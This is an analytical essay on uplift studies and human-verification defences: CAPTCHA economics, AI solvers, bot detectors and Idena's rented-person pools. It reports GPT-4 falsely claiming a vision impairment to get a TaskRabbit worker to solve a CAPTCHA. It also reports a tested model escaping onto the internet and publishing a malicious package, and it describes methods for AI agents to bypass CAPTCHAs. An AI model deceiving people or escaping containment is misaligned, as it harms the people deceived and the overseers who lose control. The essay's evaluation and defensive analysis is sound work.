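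### Harm from a single act

Like a cap on accounts, a limit on acts offers no protection when a single act is enough to do the harm. N in the formula is then 1, so the attacker pays for one credential, or $2 in the example. The fraudster who persuades a bank customer to move her savings needs one transfer, and a thief who already has the right password needs one login. The Moderator can reduce the attacker's access afterwards, but by then the money may be gone. A lower limit wouldn't help, because a site has to allow at least one act to serve a visitor at all.

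## The case for evaluating a person and a model together

If a single act can cause a catastrophe, checking only when somebody is about to carry it out is too late. AI developers therefore test their models before releasing them. The developer, as the relying party, wants to know whether anyone could do serious damage with the model's help, but most of its tests examine only the model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, describe what tests of a model alone leave out. A benchmark score shows how many of a fixed set of questions the model answers correctly, and a refusal rate shows how often it turns down harmful requests. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful material out of the model and stop once they have it, without going on to use it. Few check whether a search engine would have supplied the same material.

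A safety test of a model alone is a single-component check, and it can understate or overstate the risk. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each refusal is independent, somebody who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A beginner, however, may not be able to use the answers of a model that scores well on benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory that found less benefit than benchmark scores had led people to expect.

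A developer can see the problem without a human participant if the model can do all the harmful work itself. But a model's failure to do the work alone doesn't show that a person and the model would fail together.

### A project with five stages

Suppose a project has five stages, and all of them must succeed. A person succeeds with probability 0.2 at each of the first three stages and 0.9 at each of the last two. A model succeeds with probability 0.9 at each of the first three and 0.1 at each of the last two. If the stages are independent, the probabilities of finishing are:

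- person alone: 0.2³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.0065
- model alone: 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0073
- the better of the two at each stage: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The person and the model each finish the task less than 1% of the time alone, but about 59% of the time together. A developer that tested the model alone 1,000 times would see about seven successes and might conclude that it was nearly harmless.

The 59% figure assumes that working together doesn't lower the success rate at any stage. The person has to understand the model's work well enough to continue from it, and the model must not refuse to help. If working together reduced the success rate at every stage by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72, the pair would finish 19% of the time, which is still 30 times the person's own rate. The pair also has to know who is better at each stage. If they chose who did each stage by tossing a coin, they would finish only about 4% of the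 time.

The pair's advantage also depends on whether the stages are independent. If the first three stages depend on the same skill, so that anyone who passes one passes all three, the person alone finishes 16% of the time. If the same holds for the model, the pair finishes 73% of the time. That is 4.5 times the person's rate, compared with 91 times when the stages are independent.

A developer could find these complementary strengths by testing the person and the model separately on each stage, which takes fewer resources than studying pairs. But separate tests don't measure how much the pair loses by cooperating, or whether the pair might do better at some stage than either does alone.

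### Difference and ratio

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to a model, compared with the same person's other resources. If people succeed at rate H with their other resources and at rate HAI when they also have the model, uplift is either the difference HAI − H or the ratio

U = HAI / H.

In the five-stage example with independent stages, the difference is 58 percentage points and the ratio is 91.

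The ratio and the difference can rank models in opposite orders. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and a difference of 4 percentage points. One that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2 and a difference of 40 points. If 1,000 people try, the first model adds 40 successes and the second adds 400, so the difference is the better guide to expected harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to interpret and has no units, so it can be compared across tasks. This works for success rates but less well for quality scores, since a plan that scores 4 out of 10 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 2. The ratio is also unstable when H is close to zero. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. But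 in a small study, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If 3% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 20 has a 54% chance of producing no successes.

Researchers also use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which is unrelated to human performance.

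### Four groups

A full study compares four groups: people with only the internet, people with the internet and a model, the model alone, and experts without a model. The uplift is the difference in performance between the first two groups. Comparing the second group with the model alone shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, which divides the pair's performance by that of whichever member does better alone. A ratio below 1 means the stronger member outperforms the pair. The experts' results help interpret the uplift, since a rise from 5% to 15% is more worrying if experts score 16% than if they score 90%.

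The researchers should assign the model at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more technically skilled might choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included all four groups, though not on every task. Ten novices without a science background alternated between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 novices with technical backgrounds typically did one long task each, under a randomly assigned condition. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had "ample time", so matching the experts was probably easier than it sounds.

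Hong and colleagues tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without models for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Both groups received goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model. The participants did know, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and people who have one may do better partly because they expect to.

A model can also help somebody improve an existing plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates this from help with a new plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group plans without a model on the first day and revises with one on the second. Another plans without a model and stops, and a third plans with a model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the other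 groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps to create a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions is supposed to show how much it helps with revision. But most people can improve a plan if they get another day, and no group revises without the model, so the second comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of extra time.

Their study also defines "non-expert" in advance. For biology, participants must have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a degree in the field. The result therefore applies to people with a little training, and might be quite different for complete beginners or graduates.

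### Getting a model's best work

Elicitation means getting the best work a model can do, for example with better instructions, extra tools or more computing time. A study with poor elicitation will underestimate uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Cooperation lowered performance in those cases, as it does in the less generous versions of the five-stage example.

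Developers know that elicitation is hard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for testing models with extra computing power and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through many steps.

Studies of person-model pairs also need to prepare the people. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using models before assigning them to groups. Somebody who practises for months would presumably get more help from a model. The trial also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the amount of training and the available tools where possible, but each variation requires more participants.

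### How many people a study needs

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate. If 2% of novices succeed unaided and 10% succeed with a model, a study would need about 220 people in each group, by the standard approximation.

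Few studies are that large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, and the median study had 110 participants. A study of that size, split equally into two groups, would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the fivefold effect in the example.

Researchers also disagree about the standard of evidence. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lowers this threshold to 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the example, each group would then need about 340 people. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold and argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their position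 seems better for decisions about releasing a model, since a false alarm leads to some delay and extra safeguards, while a missed danger may cause harm that can't be undone.

A result of "no significant difference" is not in itself evidence of safety. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio on the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold effect, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled people's chances.

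After a pilot with ten participants, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that researchers should not seek statistical power at all, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend recording in detail where participants get stuck, and dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Dividing the task this way is a good idea even in studies that use significance tests, because otherwise a person who fails at the first stage provides no information about the fourth. But a study of ten people is too small to show how often a model helps, though it can show how one might.

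### The comparison group

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so people with "only the internet" may be using a model without meaning to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that participants may also use commercial models after hours or share information with one another. If the comparison group gets AI help in any of these ways, the uplift will look smaller than it is.

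Zhang and colleagues had the comparison group use a search setting without AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked models on the participants' computers and on the network, though 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group reported occasionally using AI for study assistance.

Even with a perfectly separated group, evaluators must decide which tools count as ordinary. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the previous one, and each multiplies the success rate by 1.5. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the rate is 7.6 times what it was. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline reveals the cumulative increase, although the baseline becomes harder to recreate as old tools disappear.

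### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI developers publish frameworks that say at what level of capability a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks from OpenAI and Google also describe most of their thresholds in this area in terms of help to people:

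| Developer | Help to less capable actors | Help to experts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist | For the specialist threshold, for example, the best models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to anyone with a basic relevant background | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the work without a human | For the novice threshold, tools available in 2021 |
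| Google | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold | No generative AI |

These thresholds apply to a person and a model together, and their baselines are fixed, which is sensible. But nobody has quantified "significant" or "meaningful", and the baselines differ, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Google also classifies people by resources instead of skill, which leaves it unclear where an expert with few resources belongs. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider whether other public models already offer the same capability with weaker safeguards, which partly brings back the moving baseline.

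The evidence doesn't always match the thresholds. Before release, OpenAI runs scalable tests on proxies for the dangerous capability, and adds expert red-teaming and more expensive outside evaluations when analysing whether a model has reached a threshold. It says some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed one. A test of the model alone is weakest at ruling this out, because someone using a model that fails two of five stages may be good at both. OpenAI partly makes up for this by sometimes treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out.

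A person and a model working together may become dangerous before the model is dangerous alone, so a threshold for independent action can come too late. Testing the model alone is still right for some thresholds, and such tests will matter more as models become more independent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

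The wording also keeps changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the Critical level, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Slow trials and fast models

The most practical objection is that trials take months, and new models come out in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new model halfway through their study, and only 11% of participants used it. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

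An old trial that found a large uplift can still be useful, because newer models are seldom less capable, but a trial that found little uplift goes out of date quickly.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores B₁ to Bₙ:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where earlier trials supply the weights β. A developer would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit. This would save a lot of time, but with eight benchmarks, one needs results for at least eight models to determine the weights at all, and many more to do it well. Benchmarks also stop being informative once every model scores close to 100%. And the method returns to testing the model alone, so it works only as long as the relationship between scores and uplift stays the same.

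It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a February 2026 update from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 30% to 50% of surveyed software developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Reusing old records of how long such work took would reveal little about people and models together because, as *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out, models can now do many of those tasks alone.

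*Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. In principle, multiplying the ratios from successive studies gives the total uplift, but the studies must use similar people and tasks, and their errors accumulate. The problem is less serious for laboratory novices, who aren't used to doing such work with AI.

### Tasks that stand in for the real one

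Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. If the task is too easy, the comparison group also succeeds, leaving no room for uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues had this problem in their pilot, although staff also helped participants who got stuck. They suggest making tasks harder with time limits or missing materials, but changes that help separate the groups may also make the task less realistic.

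To choose better tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether performance on one predicts performance on others like it. For example, results on a harmless task might have to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That is a modest requirement, since it can leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction against the dangerous task itself. But a benchmark has the same problem and also leaves out the person.

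The participants are also stand-ins for real attackers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist as an attacker would. A trial normally estimates the average effect on people like its participants. If the danger comes from one unusually determined person in 10,000, a trial with 153 volunteers will probably not include such a person.

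## Whether human participation is still costly to an attacker

A CAPTCHA is useful only if the human attention it demands costs an attacker something. A rate limit that accepts a solved puzzle in place of a token relies on the same assumption. The assumption can fail if people solve puzzles for very little money, as had happened by 2010, or if software solves them so well that an attacker doesn't need people, as has happened for some common puzzles since 2025. The most advanced AI agents still get stuck on other puzzles.

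### The price of a human answer

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied CAPTCHA-solving services from both sides. As customers, they spent about five months sending eight services puzzles from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. As workers, they signed up at two of the job sites that supply such services, to see which puzzles came in and what the work paid. They didn't want to help anyone get past a real site's defences, so instead of solving the puzzles they received, they relayed each one to the same service as paying customers and handed in the answer that came back.

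In 2007, job advertisements offered workers as much as $10 for 1,000 puzzle answers. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and 75 cents by 2010, and some workers earned only 50 cents. Over the same period, recruiting moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000 answers and could pay as little as $1. At 11 seconds per puzzle, 1,000 answers take about three hours, so 75 cents comes to roughly 25 cents an hour.

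The services were accurate and fast for the price. Seven of the eight companies returned correct answers 86–89% of the time, and half of all answers arrived within 14 seconds. The largest company answered at least 27 puzzles a second without reaching its limit, which suggests it had 400 to 500 people at work.

At $1 per 1,000 answers, the answers for the reseller's 500 ticket accounts cost 50 cents. The largest company could supply them in about 20 seconds, while one person taking 11 seconds per puzzle would need about an hour and a half. The reseller expects to make $40,000 on the tickets, so the puzzle is practically no deterrent. It still matters to a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per comment, because paying for an answer would use up all of that income.

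Changing the puzzle didn't help much against hired workers. Motoyama and colleagues made a test that asked people to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs, and sent it to CAPTCHA-solving services for 12 days. Workers at the most expensive service solved about 40% and got better with practice. Microsoft began using a cat-and-dog puzzle on one of its sites on December 8, 2009, and by January 17, 2010, a competing service was selling answers to it for $4 per 1,000.

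### When software was a poor investment

Software, by contrast, cost almost nothing to run in 2010, but it was expensive to write and stopped working when a site changed its puzzle. Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming forums, shows how attackers dealt with this. For years, its author had updated the program's solvers whenever forum makers changed their puzzles. In August 2009 he added a connection to human solver services, so customers could have the program answer the easy puzzles it recognised and send the rest to people.

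Motoyama and colleagues worked out when a new solver would pay for itself. If it costs C to develop and answers correctly with probability a, and a human answer costs w, the solver has to run

C / (a × w)

times before it is cheaper than hiring people. For a $10,000 solver that is right 30% of the time, and workers who earn 50 cents per 1,000, that is more than 65 million uses. reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles within about six weeks of the news that somebody had written a solver for them. To break even in that time, the solver would have had to run about 18 times a second, day and night. The owner of one service told the researchers that he had tried automated solving and found it "a big waste of time".

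Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful sites had largely beaten software, and that human labour had taken over the market. They added that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

### A model hires a worker

In the best-known case of a machine hiring a human for part of a task, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the answer. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described the exchange, which took place during a test by the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

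Researchers helped the model, including by operating the browser, though people sometimes retell the episode as a model outwitting a person on its own. An errand worker is also a very expensive way to buy something that sold for a tenth of a cent. The excuse is more interesting, because a blind customer might ask a stranger for help in the same words, and the worker had no way to check whether it was true.

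Agents can now operate a browser without researchers doing it for them, and they can hire people through sites like RentAHuman. But they have less reason than before to hire someone for an ordinary picture puzzle.

### How AI changed the arithmetic

The first general-purpose models to solve many kinds of CAPTCHA weren't cheaper than human workers. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) cites a 2025 system called Halligan, which used a commercial model and solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types. It cost $24 per 1,000 puzzles, 24 times the lowest price for human solving in 2010, and its answers were less accurate than the human ones. Another system, Oedipus, cost $30 to $130 per 1,000 puzzles and took more than 100 seconds for each (Salman and Bicakci, 2026, *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*).

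Sivakorn and Gottlieb then removed the fee by using free models that run on an ordinary laptop. They tested the models on 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions, in which the visitor selects pictures of things like buses or fire hydrants. The software passed 92.6% of them. Each session used a fresh browser that wasn't signed in to a Google account, so a good reputation with Google can't explain the result.

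The models solved only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other. The session rate is presumably higher because a visitor who fails one puzzle usually gets another. At a 58% solve rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time.

| Solver | Task | Success rate | Cost per 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired workers, 2009–10 | Puzzles from 26 sources | 80–90%, depending on the service | $1–20 |
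| Specialised software, 2009 | reCAPTCHA's distorted words | 18–30% | Almost nothing, after development |
| Oedipus, 2025 | Reasoning puzzles | 63.5% | $30–130 |
| Halligan, 2025 | 26 puzzle types | 60.7% | $24 |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026 | reCAPTCHA's pictures | 92.6% of sessions | No fee |

The larger change is in the cost of development. Sivakorn and Gottlieb had an AI assistant write their software, and also showed that someone with no technical skill can get past reCAPTCHA by instructing a common assistant in plain language. Suppose a solver now costs $20 to develop and works 92.6% of the time. The $20 is an invented price for a month's subscription to an assistant. Even against the 50-cent wage of 2010, the solver pays for itself after about 43,000 uses instead of 65 million. The largest service of 2010 handled 43,000 puzzles in less than half an hour.

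A site could still try to change its puzzles before the attacker earns the money back. Salman and Bicakci tested a version of this defence. Their solver, which improves with use, identified pictures with 85.4% accuracy. They then simulated a year in which the site altered its images every month to fool the fast part of the solver. This could cut that part's accuracy from 83% to zero. The solver recovered every month without anyone labelling new examples, although in one test the fast part only got back to 65%.

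This is good evidence against relying on small changes to the same puzzle. The simulated site never switched to a completely different kind of puzzle, which von Ahn and colleagues had recommended in 2003. Switching would probably delay the attacker longer, but the site's customers would also have to learn each new puzzle, and they are less motivated than the attacker.

### Puzzles that still stop an agent

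Soon after these results, an advanced model spent much of a long attack stuck on a CAPTCHA. In September 2026, Anthropic published the transcript of a security test in which its Mythos 5 model got onto the real internet by mistake and tried to register an account at PyPI, a public index of Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the CAPTCHA on the registration page stumped the model. In *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026), the data scientist Colin Fraser estimates that about 95% of the 1,022-page transcript was spent on CAPTCHAs. That was an offhand estimate on social media, but he also found that the model had spent half an hour on puzzles to get an email address it had already created.

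The model eventually got past the CAPTCHA, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), so the puzzle was less effective than the headlines suggested. Anthropic says the model tried and failed to pay for a phone number, but still registered an account and published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed.

The CAPTCHA imposed a delay, which is more useful the more times the attacker has to go through it. If every ticket account took half an hour, the reseller would need 250 hours of computing for 500 accounts, and might miss the sale. Someone who wants to publish one malicious package needs only one account and can wait. Neither delay takes up the attacker's own attention, because nobody has to watch the agent fail.

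Controlled tests also show uneven performance. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model solved 9%. The five leading models could almost always read distorted text, but their best result at clicking icons in a given order was 55.5%. Success rates fell when the page contained distracting material, and fell further when the test also checked whether the model's clicks and drags fitted its answer.

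All of these models are now at least a generation old. In 2025, the best agent in a similar test by Luo, Li and colleagues solved 40% of the puzzles, compared with 93.3% for humans. The two tests used different puzzles, so the rise from 40% to 90% isn't an exact measure of progress, but today's models are unlikely to do worse. A site that picked the puzzle agents find hardest would less than double an attacker's cost per success, because an agent that succeeds 55.5% of the time needs 1.8 attempts on average.

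Sivakorn and Gottlieb's small free models passed more than 90% of sessions, while a far more capable model struggled for hours. The puzzles were different, but so was the way the models worked. A general agent has to find the puzzle on the screen, work out the solution and click in the right places, often against a time limit. A dedicated solver does only this and is prepared in advance. An attacker can use the agent to run the operation and the solver to handle the puzzles, much as Xrumer's customers combined software and people. Testing an agent alone therefore understates what an attacker can do with it.

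Training can also build the skill into the agent. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained freely available models on seven types of puzzle. The models' success rate on new puzzles of these types rose from about 30% to over 80%, and they kept their ability to do other computer tasks. The improvement carried over only partly to a collection of 26 real-world puzzles.

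### Attention checks in surveys

Online surveys depend on human attention more directly than websites do, because researchers pay respondents for it. Researchers insert attention checks, such as a question that tells the respondent to choose "strongly disagree", to catch people who click without reading. For years these checks also caught simple bots.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that an AI respondent he had built passed 99.8% of such checks. It maintained a consistent persona and adjusted its answers to that persona's age and education. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent typically earned around $1.50, so anyone who got such a program onto a survey panel would keep the difference.

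Survey fraud reverses the economics of solver services, which paid people to do work that software couldn't do. Fraudsters now use software to collect payments meant for human respondents. Attention checks are an especially weak defence because they test for careful reading, which models do more reliably than bored people. Never missing one in a long survey may even be a small reason for suspicion.

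Real panel members can also have a model write some of their answers. The panel company has then recruited a genuine, unique person, who may answer the attention checks personally, but the researcher still gets a model's opinions.

### What invisible checks detect

Background scores have largely replaced puzzles. They may be a better test of whether attackers still need a human, because an AI agent that can solve a puzzle might still move the mouse like a machine.

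Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five bot detection systems on tasks like filling in a sign-up form or writing a review. Each system was tested on 150 sessions, a third run by simple scripts, a third by tools that take over a real browser, and a third by AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Systems that analysed behaviour did much better than those that relied mainly on device and network data.

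Roundtable, which makes the system that came first, admits several limits to its test. It didn't measure how often the systems wrongly flag humans, and it didn't modify the bots to disguise them further. The score for hCaptcha, a competitor, is also too generous. Roundtable counted a session as detected if hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it, but many agents refused to try, and an attacker could get around that by finding a model that doesn't refuse. Most of the agents that did try solved the puzzle easily.

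The Proof of Human benchmark of October 2026 reported results separately for scripts and AI agents, which is more useful than one overall rate. hCaptcha and Cloudflare's Turnstile caught 95–100% of the scripted bots but few or none of the agents. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of the agents but missed a scripted browser configured to look like an ordinary one. The benchmark's author sells a competing product, so the choice of bots and settings deserves some caution. The near-perfect scores on scripts are more believable, because a vendor would have little reason to invent them for its competitors.

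OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 in Roundtable's earlier test, so reCAPTCHA v3 may not catch agents reliably. The results evidently depend on which agent visits and on any changes made since to the agent or to reCAPTCHA.

Vendors dispute that they are losing. In a February 2026 report quoted by United Nations University, hCaptcha says its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI. hCaptcha (2026) also describes many countermeasures it has added against agents that operate a browser. Roundtable argues that models may reach the same answers as people through a measurably different process, and that this difference will grow as models get bigger. That could be true of models that haven't been trained to imitate people, but attackers have good reason to train them that way. Neither company has published a test against an attacker who did.

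These benchmarks also don't distinguish hostile agents from welcome ones. They count every detected agent as a success, even one that behaves exactly like a blind customer's assistant. hCaptcha says legitimate agents should identify themselves, and complains that some agent companies evade detection in the same ways as criminals. But a company whose agent identifies itself risks having its customers blocked, so many companies won't identify their agents until sites treat identified agents better.

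### The case for keeping cheap filters

A defender of CAPTCHAs can accept nearly all of this and still want to keep them, because crude scripts are free to run in huge numbers and a filter that stops 95% of them removes a lot of junk for little money. An attacker who wants to get through has to switch to an agent, a solver or hired workers, all of which cost more than a script.

This is a good argument for filtering spam, but the filter then only makes an act more expensive. Passing it no longer shows that a human performed the act.

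The filter's value depends on the size of that price rise. If a successful act costs an attacker c₀ without the filter and c₁ with it, the filter deters only acts worth more than c₀ and less than c₁. Suppose a fake comment costs a hundredth of a cent without a CAPTCHA and a tenth of a cent with one. The CAPTCHA then stops a spammer who earns a twentieth of a cent per comment, but not the reseller, whose accounts are worth $80 each. As solvers get cheaper, c₁ falls towards c₀ and the filter deters fewer acts, even if it still catches nearly every script.

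Motoyama and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that even fairly simple puzzles drive away a substantial number of potential customers. The ticket seller could easily lose more from one fan leaving than the 50 cents the reseller spends on the puzzles.

Researchers could measure how much a given check adds to an attacker's costs by comparing the open-market price of 1,000 working accounts with the check switched on and with it switched off. Detection rates can't settle the argument because they don't include those costs. Sellers would use the cheapest mix of scripts, agents and people, so the price would cover the hybrids that a test of any one component misses. Motoyama and colleagues similarly bought answers to puzzles. Someone repeating their study today should buy finished accounts and check a few weeks later how many still work.

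The site would also have to measure how many honest visitors give up or fail. A ticket seller could do this by randomly switching the check on for some sales and off for others, then comparing completed purchases and later reports of abuse. Randomly assigning individual visitors would work less well, since an attacker could reload the page until no puzzle appeared.

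## Whether the verified person controls the account

To get past a personhood check, the reseller has to find 500 people who will each let somebody else use their account. In April 2026, World announced a "Concert Kit" that helps artists reserve tickets for verified humans, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). How well the kit keeps resellers out depends on how many people will lend an account, and for how much.

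The best evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019 with the promise of one account, one vote and one reward for each verified person. Its transactions are public, so researchers could follow what happened to the accounts after the check.

### How Idena checked people

According to Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman's *Compressed to 0*, everybody with an account took a test at a fixed time every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles called FLIPs. A FLIP shows the same pictures in two orders, one that tells a story people can follow and one that makes no sense. Participants made the puzzles for one another. A new account had to pass four tests to reach the top status, "human", and an account that kept missing or failing tests eventually lost its status altogether.

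Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could take it for more than one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues think, based only on anecdotes, that a few very quick people managed two, or very rarely three. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, which ended in May 2022, but today's models would probably do much better.

Idena also found a way to stop people selling their accounts. It paid participants in its own currency and locked 20% of their earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so destroyed the account. This meant buyers couldn't trust sellers, who could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the stake after the sale. The stake grew as the account earned more, so sellers of older accounts had more to gain by cheating.

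This seems to have worked, because Ohlhaver and colleagues found that the stake discouraged the trade in accounts. Operators rented people instead.

### From selling accounts to renting people

As Idena grew, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that a single program held all the keys in each group. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, as many as the ticket reseller needs. The operator paid them in local currency to take the tests or find others to take them.

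Some operators gave their recruits modified software that hid the key, so these recruits never learned that it existed. Ohlhaver and colleagues call them "strong puppets". "Semi-strong" puppets had their key but didn't understand what it was for. Idena put warnings on the puzzles to tell people what they were giving up, but the pools kept growing. Recruits only occasionally took control from an operator. One operator complained of a theft, but as far as the records show, a participant had just taken the key and left with the stake and the pooled rewards.

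In March 2021, Idena stopped fighting the pools and tried to bring them into the open. An account could now officially delegate to a pool, and the operator no longer needed its key. The pool also had to run only one node, the software that keeps the network going, instead of one for each account. If a pool has a accounts, each of which earns c from the tests and m from running the network, and if t is the cost of a person's time and n the cost of a node, its profit changed from

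a × (c + m − t − n) to a × (c + m − t) − n.

As an invented example, suppose an account earns $2 a round, a person's time costs $1 and a node costs $2. A pool of 500 accounts would lose $500 a round under the old rule and make $498 under the new one. Pools became easier to see and cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while people who ran their own account fell from 62% to 27%.

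### Finding the operators

A pool may be innocent, since a family might share one for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore looked for signs that an operator still held the members' keys even though delegation had made this unnecessary. They manually examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts.

One sign was that dozens of accounts joined or closed within moments of one another, probably because a program was signing for all of them. Operators also kept the rewards and sent them to an exchange instead of passing them on to members' accounts. New members handed over even the rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them. When an account closed, its stake went to the operator too. All 31 pools showed these patterns, with minor exceptions in two.

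Ohlhaver and colleagues then traced payments between pools and treated pools with financial ties as one entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022, these 23 held at least about 40% of all accounts and controlled the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest held about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The network had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the three largest averaged more than 900 each.

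The true share may be higher. Another 84 pools of intermediate size held 21.5% of accounts, and nobody checked them for shared keys, but their wallets were suspiciously empty, much like those of the confirmed pools.

Two of the three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of them, Nikulin, is a founder of the network. The results are unflattering to Idena, which makes them easier to believe. But Idena later replaced the design that failed, and a founder has some interest in blaming the old design. The transactions are public, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis.

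### People who act like bots

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish de jure from de facto resistance to Sybil attacks. De jure resistance means filtering out bots, so that each account has a real person behind it. De facto resistance means also filtering out people who act like bots because they lack the knowledge or control to make their own decisions about the account. Idena achieved de jure resistance but not de facto resistance.

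The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the operator's control is better than the evidence for the person's ignorance. Shared keys show that the operator could control the account, but the person might have known this and happily let a trusted operator handle everything. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that with so many accounts involved, one would expect some advertisements for such a service, or a few complaints and lawsuits from dissatisfied customers, and they found none. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also said openly that they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator shared pictures of children taking part, though it is unclear whether the children were paid or just thought it was a game.

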